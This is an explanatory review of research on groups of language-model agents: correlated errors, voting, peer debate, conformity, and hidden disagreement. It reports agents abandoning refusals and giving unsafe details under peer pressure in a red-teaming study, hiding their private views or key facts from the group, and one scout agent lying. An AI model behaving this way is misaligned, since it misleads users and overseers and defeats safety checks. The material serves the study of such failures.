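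Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but their errors are still far from independent, which the jury theorem requires them to be. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% would be expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The problem could therefore grow as models improve.

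Some of this agreement has ordinary causes. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Kim and colleagues' figure also differs from *r*. It measures whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while *r* measures whether they are wrong on the same questions.

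Kohli (2026) measured *r* directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel beat a typical member, which scored about 68%, so a vote is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best.

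Many of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But this probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The correlation rose when Kohli had the models reason step by step before answering.

Other tasks give still higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three companies' models made stock-market calls with a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Safety judging offers an encouraging exception. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that when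 four judges changed verdicts on clear items without good reason, any two of them did so on largely different items, so a majority vote should remove much of that kind of error. Because the correlation varies so much with the task, a designer has to measure it for the errors that matter.

### Mixing models

A panel of different models is usually more accurate than a panel of copies of one model, if the models are all about equally good. Chen compared three answers from one strong model with one answer from each of three different models of similar accuracy. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.80 and the different models' errors 0.42, so by the formula the copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters and the mixed panel to about 1.6. The mixed panel was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike,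 its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

Weaker members can easily cancel this gain. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and joins two others who are each right 60% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the stronger one. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

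When any one member can veto an action, a weak member cannot outvote the others, so adding one never lowers the share of hazards caught. The only drawback is its false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by each of two different models found 56.7% of the known errors, while two reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a second model mostly found the same bugs as the first and added false alarms. A weaker model is worth including if it catches problems the others miss and raises few false alarms.

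Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

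Their formula shows why. If two checkers each miss 20% of problems, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each checker's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. So a developer should usually choose a more accurate checker over a less correlated one. In the experiment, the share that both checkers missed ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, and testing the actual pair is a much better guide than knowing who made the models.

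### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Many systems call in a human only when their members disagree, so no human checks the errors that all the members share. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, found the same problem in a system that sorts security alerts by severity using two conventional classifiers rather than language models. When the classifiers disagreed, the more severe rating won, which cut the share of alerts rated too low from 4.8% to 2.2%. Both classifiers agreed in 90.6% of the dangerous errors that remained, partly because the rule had already fixed most of the errors where they disagreed. But when the researchers made one classifier slightly more accurate, the two disagreed less often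 and the share of alerts rated too low went up.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Training a model to contradict itself less can therefore improve its result on this test without removing the errors it shares with others.

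## Rounds of critique and revision among peers

A vote cannot repair an error that most members share, because nobody gets a chance to point it out. In peer debate, several agents see one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. An agent that reads a colleague's reasoning might notice a mistake in it, or in its own. (In another kind of debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides.)

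### How peer debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work follows. Several copies of one model first answer a question separately and write out their reasoning. A program then pastes the others' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. Any critique usually happens while an agent writes its revision, not in a separate step. All agents revise at the same time, and the exchange repeats for a number of rounds that the designer usually fixes in advance. If the agents still disagree at the end, the program takes the most common answer.

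One of Du and colleagues' examples pairs two different models on a word problem. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the file has downloaded, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The right answer is 160 minutes: 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file. ChatGPT answered 120 because it counted only the remaining 60% of the file after the restart. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 100, which was also wrong, but its reasoning included the correct time for downloading the whole file. After reading that reasoning, ChatGPT changed its answer to 160. A vote between the two first answers could not have produced the right one, because both were wrong.

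Early results were promising. Using three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67% for a single agent to 82%, while a majority vote without discussion reached only 69%. On school mathematics problems, a single agent scored 77%, a vote 81% and debate 85%, though with 100 problems the gap between voting and debate could be due to chance. These gains are now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from early 2023. But Du and colleagues also saw signs of problems that later studies confirmed. They found the agents "agreeable", and got better answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. Groups sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

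It is also unclear when a debate should stop. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three agents built on a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, discuss knowledge and reasoning questions for seven turns and vote after each turn. Of 5,486 discussions, 286 ended with a better answer than after the first turn and 411 with a worse one. The rest ended no better or worse. Answers to ethics questions also got worse the longer the agents talked. Stopping as soon as all the agents agree would save effort, but they would then keep any wrong answer they had agreed on early.

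### What discussion adds to a vote

Peer debate includes a vote, so a group that debates may beat a single agent even if the discussion adds nothing. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of voting and discussion by comparing debates among five agents with a vote on the same agents' first answers. Averaged over seven sets of questions, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right 72.1% of the time. A vote raised this to 76.9%, while the best form of debate raised it only to 73.8%. Llama-3.1-8B was right 62.0% of the time alone, 72.4% with a vote and 69.9% with the best form of debate.

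Discussion reduced accuracy most on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found their largest gain over voting. Voting among Qwen agents gave the right answer 99% of the time, but after three rounds in which every agent saw all the others' answers, the group was right only 67% of the time. Debate beat voting by two or three points on some question sets, including medical ones.

Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of the total weight *S*. If the agent sees *n* answers from agents whose average belief is also *p*, it can expect *np* of them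 to be right. Its expected belief after the round is then

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Here, that quantity is belief in the right answer, which discussion can strengthen or weaken in any particular debate but does not change on average.

Suppose three agents each begin with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The first round of exchange can go four ways:

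| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75.0% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. If two of the three were right, every agent's belief is now 62.5%. When they answer again, the second exchange moves that belief to 45.5%, 54.5%, 63.6% or 72.7%, and the weighted average is still 62.5%.

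In this example, the accuracy of the majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8% on the first answers to 64.2% after one round and 63.9% after two. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the agents are more likely to be wrong together because they have all updated on the same answers.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Agents in the model count answers and ignore arguments, so a proof carries no more weight than a lucky guess. In the download problem, by contrast, ChatGPT took a correct step from a wrong answer. The theorem therefore implies that discussion improves accuracy only if right answers win over more agents than their numbers alone would, but it doesn't prove that debate is useless. If every right answer in the example added two units of weight instead of one, the average belief would rise from 60% to about 66% after one round.

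Choi and colleagues created such an advantage artificially. Whenever an agent gave the right answer, they kept that answer fixed, so later rounds could only change wrong answers. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, improved on ordinary debate but was less accurate on average than a plain vote.

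Only experiments can settle whether right answers have a natural advantage. In most of Choi and colleagues' tests, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts. In one test, on formal logic, it fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

### When discussion makes answers worse

Other experiments have found larger losses. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed models of different ability to see whether the stronger ones would help the weaker ones improve. They had three agents debate 100 questions from each of three tests for two rounds, repeated the experiment five times, and compared the final vote with a vote on the agents' first answers.

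When two Llama agents debated with one weaker agent, Mistral-7B, the group lost 8.0 points on common-sense questions, 8.2 on general knowledge and 6.8 on school mathematics. The weak agent was probably not the only cause, because three Llama agents debating without it also lost about 4 points on each test. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, debated with one weaker agent, scores changed by between −2.2 and +1.0 points, which is about the size of the measurement error. Some mixed groups improved, such as one GPT-4o-mini with two Llama agents, which gained 4.4 points on mathematics. The experiment shows that a majority of stronger agents can do worse after debating with a weaker one, but not that this usually happens.

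Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would score points only for being correct did not help, and in many cases they changed right answers to wrong ones more often.

Agents may not need peers to benefit from a second look at a problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared ten agents that debated for three rounds with ten that reread and revised only their own answers before voting. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics and science questions. Debate scored 1.7 to 27.6 points lower in all six pairings of model and test, though the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every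 agent had to read nine others' reasoning.

The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on mathematics, which scored 48.3% with self-correction and 20.7% with debate. Agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. At least one agent in the group had the right answer on 53% of the problems, so the group often voted for a wrong answer when one of its members had the right one. By contrast, debate made Qwen's agents more united but less accurate on the science questions, where an average of 90% of them gave the same final answer after debate, compared with 82% after self-correction.

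Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave some agents reasoning about unrelated problems in place of their peers' reasoning. For Qwen on mathematics, this scored 63.2%, compared with 58.8% for debate. Relevant reasoning from peers therefore helped less than irrelevant reasoning, although the irrelevant text may have contained useful methods. The design may also have disadvantaged debate somewhat, because the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which is often too short to check a calculation. Still, peer debate ought to beat a single-model baseline like this one.

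### Why harmful revisions are hard to block

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) argues that blocking bad revisions while keeping good ones is much harder than it seems. A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so to decide whether to block it, a system must determine whether that answer was right. A system that could tell would have little need for the debate.

Any such filter thus depends on how well the agent's own signals show whether it is right. Hu tested several signals, including models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave their answers, and their internal activity. Hu scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. To catch about 95% of the harmful revisions, a filter also had to block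 most of the useful ones.

Hu then changed the models' internal activity directly, pushing it along the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones. If this made a model trust itself only when it was right, harmful revisions should have fallen while useful ones continued. At settings a developer might use, the push changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together. Very strong pushes on one small model reduced harmful revisions more, but also suppressed many useful ones.

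When agents in a group revise repeatedly, the outcome depends heavily on their first answers. On a test built around common misconceptions, groups ended up right 71% to 100% of the time when most agents began with the right answer, but at most 32% of the time when most began with a wrong one. Increasing the group from six agents to 24 made no difference, and correct minorities lost to the majority in at least 71% of cases. In the toy example above, three wrong first answers likewise make the next round more likely to go wrong.

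Hu's agents saw how many peers had chosen each answer, and sometimes how confident those peers were, but no arguments. The experiment therefore excluded the kind of help ChatGPT got from Bard. Hu also cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) in which debate did better when agents started from diverse answers and took well-calibrated confidence into account. But the reasoning about filters applies whatever the agents say to one another, unless the group obtains new information, such as the result of a calculation or a search. At the clinic, the tester who opens the log and sees patients' names contributes more than another reviewer rereading the approvals.

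Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best of 2026, and a stronger model may be better at recognising a good argument. All of them measured accuracy rather than whether peers can talk one another out of a dangerous reply. Peers could do better at that, because an agent may find it easier to recognise a dangerous reply than to solve a hard mathematics problem.

### Debating unsafe requests

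*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests designed to draw out harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming. Three small models from different companies answered each request, read one another's answers, and criticised or revised them over three rounds. LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, then labelled every answer. If any was unsafe, another model read the whole discussion and wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong, which the agents could use in later debates.

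In one version, an extra agent asked the others to justify their claims and explain gaps in their reasoning. The researchers then gave this version a memory of lessons, which they built in several ways. Agents could receive the five most relevant lessons as text, train further on all the lessons, or do both. Alternatively, the system could turn lessons into rules for rejecting matching requests before any agent answered them.

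| Arrangement | Unsafe answers, HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | Unsafe answers, CoSafe (harmful requests within a conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 38.7% | 7.4% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 6.5% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Self-critique without peers | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Questioner and lessons as text | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Questioner and training on lessons | 14.1% | 4.3% |
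| Questioner, text and training | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Questioner and rejection rules | 3.6% | 2.5% |

Peer debate made the answers safer on both tests, and adding a member who only asked questions made them safer still. These results are better than most of the accuracy results would suggest. Some of the questioner's benefit may come from its model, GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the three debaters' models.

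The comparison with self-critique again complicates the case for debate. On HarmBench, agents that revised their own answers according to a fixed rule gave fewer unsafe answers than agents that debated without memory, though on CoSafe self-critique did slightly worse than not revising at all. Asad and colleagues attribute the large further reductions in unsafe answers to a combination of debate and memory, but in their main comparison only the debating agents had a memory. A single agent with the same lessons might have improved as much. The rejection rules act before any discussion begins, so debate contributes to them only by supplying the failures from which the system learns. Agents with memory rarely refused safe questions and remained about as accurate as before, so blanket refusal does not explain the reductions.

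The percentages are based on every answer by every agent in every round. They do not measure the safety of a final group decision, because the group never makes one. If one agent gives instructions for a weapon and two refuse, the rate of harmful answers is one in three, but a user who receives all three replies has the instructions.

Discussion also made some answers less safe. Llama and Phi, a small model from Microsoft, often began with a brief refusal and then gave unsafe details as they responded to the other agents' questions and objections. This happened most in a version where one extra agent attacked every answer and another praised it, whether or not the answer was safe. An agent that gives way to objections will sometimes abandon a refusal it should have kept. Asad and colleagues treat these failures as useful because each becomes a lesson. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but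 a deployed group would need to stop the unsafe reply before anyone saw it.

### How discussion shifts moral judgments

Many questions about conduct have no agreed answer that a classifier could check. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were about harming a few people to benefit many, and others were about making sacrifices for strangers. Six agents answered in turn for four rounds, and each could read the whole conversation. Each model also answered alone, with the same instructions, which told it that it belonged to a group. Any systematic difference between the group and solo answers should therefore come from the interaction.

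For most models, a single agent's answers did not reliably predict a group's answers. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, as agents picked up one another's positions and stated them more strongly. The average of six different models' separate answers was also a poor predictor of their answers as a group.

Erisken and colleagues then had an AI judge classify the reasons that agents gave for their answers. In groups made up of copies of one model, the judge attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.7% of those from Llama, but only 0.2% of those from Gemini. Because the models differ so much, replacing one model in a group could change how the whole group behaves. In another arrangement, agents communicated only through a supervisor. When the researchers told the supervisor to talk the agents out of their first answers,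 the share of responses showing peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%.

These figures need some caution because an agent's stated reason may not be why it changed its answer, and the judge could misread that reason. The researchers also chose instructions that led most groups to agree by the fourth round, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would converge without them. A single agent's moral position is not very stable either. When Erisken and colleagues reversed both a statement and the scale, so that the same view should have produced the same score, many models gave quite different scores. And because the questions have no agreed answers, a shift towards the group is not necessarily a change for the worse. The main finding for safety is that a developer who tests a single copy of a model may not learn what a group of copies will recommend.

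A test that scores one reply to one prompt would have recorded the opening refusals from Llama and Phi as safe and missed what those models wrote two rounds later. To catch such changes, a developer has to test the whole conversation, with the same mix of models and number of rounds that the group will use. Even that test would not cover what agents do with tools, which neither RedDebate nor MAEBE gave them. Agents that had learned from a thousand debates to refuse dangerous requests could still send the names of the clinic's patients to the monitoring firm, because nobody in that case asks for anything harmful.

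## When agents voice disagreement and when they withhold it

Voting, critique and revision cannot take an objection into account if no agent raises it. An agent that disagrees may still go along with the majority, and an agent that has the decisive fact may never mention it. Both look like agreement in a transcript, so researchers need other ways to find them.

### Comparing public and private answers

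Researchers usually detect withheld disagreement by asking each agent twice, once in public and once in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, had groups of five agents act as a hiring panel. In each round, every agent posted a recommendation for the others to read. In a separate query, the researchers gave the agent the same notes and discussion record, asked for its own answer, and promised that nobody on the panel would see it. An agent is withholding if it states the majority's answer in public and gives a different one in private.

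The private answer is not necessarily what the agent believes, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that it is. It is the same model's response to a different prompt, and the promise of secrecy might suggest that the researcher expects a different answer. The private answer was also less likely to have moved to the majority when the agent had to give both answers in a single reply than when a separate query asked for the private one.

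*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether having an audience changes an agent's answer by comparing its public and off-the-record decisions. Two copies of one model played roles such as a junior researcher and a senior academic deciding whether to submit a manuscript. Without further context, the junior agent's two decisions differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt made open disagreement risky for that agent, they differed about 40% of the time, although nothing in the prompt told it to agree. In that condition, the figure was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some off-the-record replies, the agent gave career risk as its reason, so a role that comes with a career can apparently be enough to make an agent hide its disagreement.

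*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested larger groups. Twenty agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office, and 16 of them were prompted to privately oppose it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these 16 agents did not oppose the policy in public. One participant then voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same. In seven of the models, open opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of scenarios, a much weaker effect than a single ally had in Asch's experiments. But the prompt that gave the agents their views also told them they wanted to fit in, and YS counted neutral remarks as conformity. When the prompt left out both the instruction to fit in and the claim that most others supported the policy, conformity was still 52% to 92%. The experiment is better evidence that agents can play people who hide their views than of how often agents hide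 views of their own.

People conform both because they treat the majority as evidence and because they want its approval. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both motives in up to five of six models. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises the results, agents conformed more when their names were on the ballots, when votes would count in a performance review, and when they would go on working with the same colleagues. None of these conditions is evidence about which answer is right. The same work reports that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant sharply reduced conformity in two model families, which supports the idea that models pick up deference from human text.

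### How much withholding a group can survive

Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model of a large group in which almost everyone has the wrong answer and a few members have the right one. The model predicts whether the right answer will spread to the rest of the group or disappear.

When the visible majority contradicts the answer an agent last gave in private, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. If it does so, its private answer follows with probability *a*, the internalization rate. Otherwise the agent states its own answer and may then reconsider. If everyone it sees disagrees, it reconsiders with probability ρ and settles on the right answer with probability *r*. With less disagreement, it is proportionally less likely to reconsider. The net correction rate,

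*g* = ρ(2*r* − 1),

measures how much more often reconsideration leads to the right answer than away from it.

Now take one of the few members with the right answer. With probability *c* it gives way in public, and it then keeps its answer in private with probability 1 − *a*. With probability 1 − *c* it speaks up. It then keeps its answer with probability 1 − ρ(1 − *r*), and wins over ρ*r* others on average. Adding these up gives the factor by which the correct minority grows in a round:

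*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ρ(1 − *r*) + ρ*r*) = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which happens when *c* is below the critical rate

*c*\* = *g* / (*g* + *a*).

If ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8, then *g* = 0.6. With *a* = 0.5, the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.3, the minority grows by a factor of 1.27 a round, and at 0.7 it shrinks by a factor of 0.83. Ten correct members in a group of 1,000 would become about 33 after five rounds in the first case and about four in the second. (In the full model, others hear a statement one round later. This slows both the growth and the decline but does not move the critical rate.)

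If agents never internalize what they say (*a* = 0), the critical rate is 1, so the group can recover unless its agents withhold all disagreement. If reconsidering is no better than guessing between two options, *g* is zero and voicing more disagreement does not help. With *g* = 0 and no withholding, the growth factor is exactly 1, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' result that discussion leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged. Withholding mainly endangers groups that start out wrong, because a group whose first majority is right can usually stay right even above the critical rate, as long as *g* is positive.

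### Testing the model on hiring panels

In the hiring task, the stronger candidate was the one with more favourable findings in total. All five agents read a briefing that contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had three private notes, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they each saw four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. Up to three agents in a group had enough notes to identify the stronger candidate on their own. The discussion lasted three rounds, and each agent could share one private note per round.

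Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models under three conditions. In the first, they told agents to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else. In the second, they added no instruction, and in the third, they told agents that the team valued agreement and would judge them on cohesion. Agents stated the majority's answer more often as the pressure to agree increased. The gain from discussion (the final majority's accuracy minus the first majority's) fell as a group's withholding rate rose further above its critical rate.

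The researchers then tested whether withholding caused the loss by setting the rate of withholding themselves in groups built on four of the models. The gain nearly vanished when a program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's. When the program instead used each agent's private answer, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had no hidden disagreement to reveal.

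This result makes "withholding" a slightly misleading name for *c*, which also counts rounds in which the agent's private answer moved to the majority along with its public one. For models that reason before they answer, most of the counted rounds were of this kind. These agents no longer disagreed with the majority, and the evidence available at the time favoured the majority's answer. Agents whose public and private answers differed were mainly GPT-4o-mini agents and agents in groups given the cohesion instruction. Telling agents to be honest may therefore do little for many current models, because their honest answer has already changed.

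Reasoning models withheld disagreement less often than the others, but they internalized the majority's answer so often that they stayed above their critical rates under all three instructions. Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting in one case, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. Agents were then more likely to keep a private answer that differed from the majority's. Reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that pointed to the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence but made worse use of it. These results are weak grounds for making deployed agents reason less, since agents need reasoning for their work and this task required little more than counting.

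The model fits other tasks less well. The gain again fell as excess withholding rose on HiddenBench, a set of group decisions, and on a medical test, but the relationship was unclear on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. MuSiQue's net correction rate was negative in every setting, so the model predicted no recovery from a wrong majority, yet groups still improved. Mansuri and colleagues point out that wrong answers in free text split among many alternatives, and that a shared document stays visible whatever the majority says. The model also underestimated how often hiring panels recovered from a wrong start, because it does not account for a new fact changing everyone's mind. It describes a very large group, while the experiments used four or five agents. It is more useful for ranking arrangements than for calculating how much withholding a particular team can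 tolerate.

Private answers can even shift further than public ones. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question while three of them kept repeating a false answer. The other seven gave that answer in private in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. More often they ignored it or hedged. When the researchers asked the agents for their own view, leaving aside what the group had said, the agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. Agents that still gave the right answer in private contradicted the false claim in the discussion in only 61.9% of turns. Someone monitoring only the transcript would have underestimated how far the false answer had spread.

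Huang and colleagues also found a pattern that fits internalization. Among agents that spoke first in a round and had the right answer beforehand, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim later gave the false answer in private, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Endorsing the claim may cause the switch, but agents that were already unsure may also be the most likely to endorse it.

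### Facts that nobody mentions

An agent can answer honestly and still leave out a fact that would have changed the group's decision. Human groups do this on hidden profile tasks, where the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that the water level in the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, just as neither coder's work in the clinic was dangerous on its own.

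Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best groups, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. To find out where the process breaks down, Li and colleagues varied the arrangement for groups of four GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks:

| Arrangement | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
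| A secretary agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents learn that others may have different facts | 36.7% |
| Instruction to share all information | 46.7% |
| One agent has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Two agents have instructions to dissent | 34.2% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts first | 96.7% |

With only three tasks, small differences in the table mean little, but the effect of forced disclosure is too large to dismiss. The agents could combine the facts once they had them. The secretary's summaries did not fix the problem, which suggests that agents were failing to mention facts rather than forgetting them. Asking agents to share everything closed only about half the gap to a single agent with all the facts, so a developer would do better to have the program enforce disclosure. Enforcing it is harder outside a test, where an agent may know thousands of things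 about a codebase and cannot tell which of them matter to someone else.

The assigned dissenter more than doubled accuracy, which is encouraging after Nemeth's findings about devil's advocates in human groups. Adding a second dissenter made the results worse, probably because the group then struggled to reach a decision. Longer discussions did not reliably help, and accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20.

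Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do. Anthropic's hidden profile test suggests that the strongest models may be overcoming the problem, since groups built on Mythos 5 usually chose the better of the two options. Groups built on the other models chose it less than half the time, so discussion did not correct for the misleading facts they all shared. Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better, but the evidence depends heavily on Mythos 5, which did far better than the rest.

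Listening to a lone member also has risks. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the share of good decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting in general would help with hidden profiles but also make the agents easier to deceive. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can learn, to some extent, to distinguish a lone member who is right from one who is lying.

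### What remains inside an agent that gives in

Asking an agent privately only produces another statement. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. A model has to identify the country as Spain and then its capital as Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

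Ni and Zou examined activity in the model's intermediate layers just before the second answer, using a method that translates this activity into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They checked how often the unspoken step, such as Spain, was among the top 100 words in a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted how often an unrelated step was. If an agent has just switched to the majority's answer, a high score means that it is still working out part of its original answer. They repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

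| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score for those that gave in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score for those that gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their first answer was hidden, agents of all four models that gave in still represented the unspoken step. They must have worked it out again from the question, since they could not have copied it from their earlier reply. Hiding that reply also made the smaller Qwen model give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Letting agents see their own earlier answers could be an easy way to reduce conformity, though it made Llama conform more.

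Ni and Zou then artificially strengthened the original step in agents that had given in, and found that the abandoned reasoning was still usable, at least in the Qwen models. At the most effective setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step. The difference was smaller for the larger Qwen model (19% against 9%), and strengthening the step had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

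None of this proves that the agents still believed their first answers. A model might represent Spain whenever it reads a question about the Sagrada Família, whatever answer it then reaches. A low score doesn't prove that an agent changed its mind either, because agents told to state a given answer also scored low. When three copies of a model debated freely, a first-round vote based on their activations was slightly less accurate than one based on what they said. The method might help a monitor detect superficial agreement, but the monitor can't use it to determine who is right.

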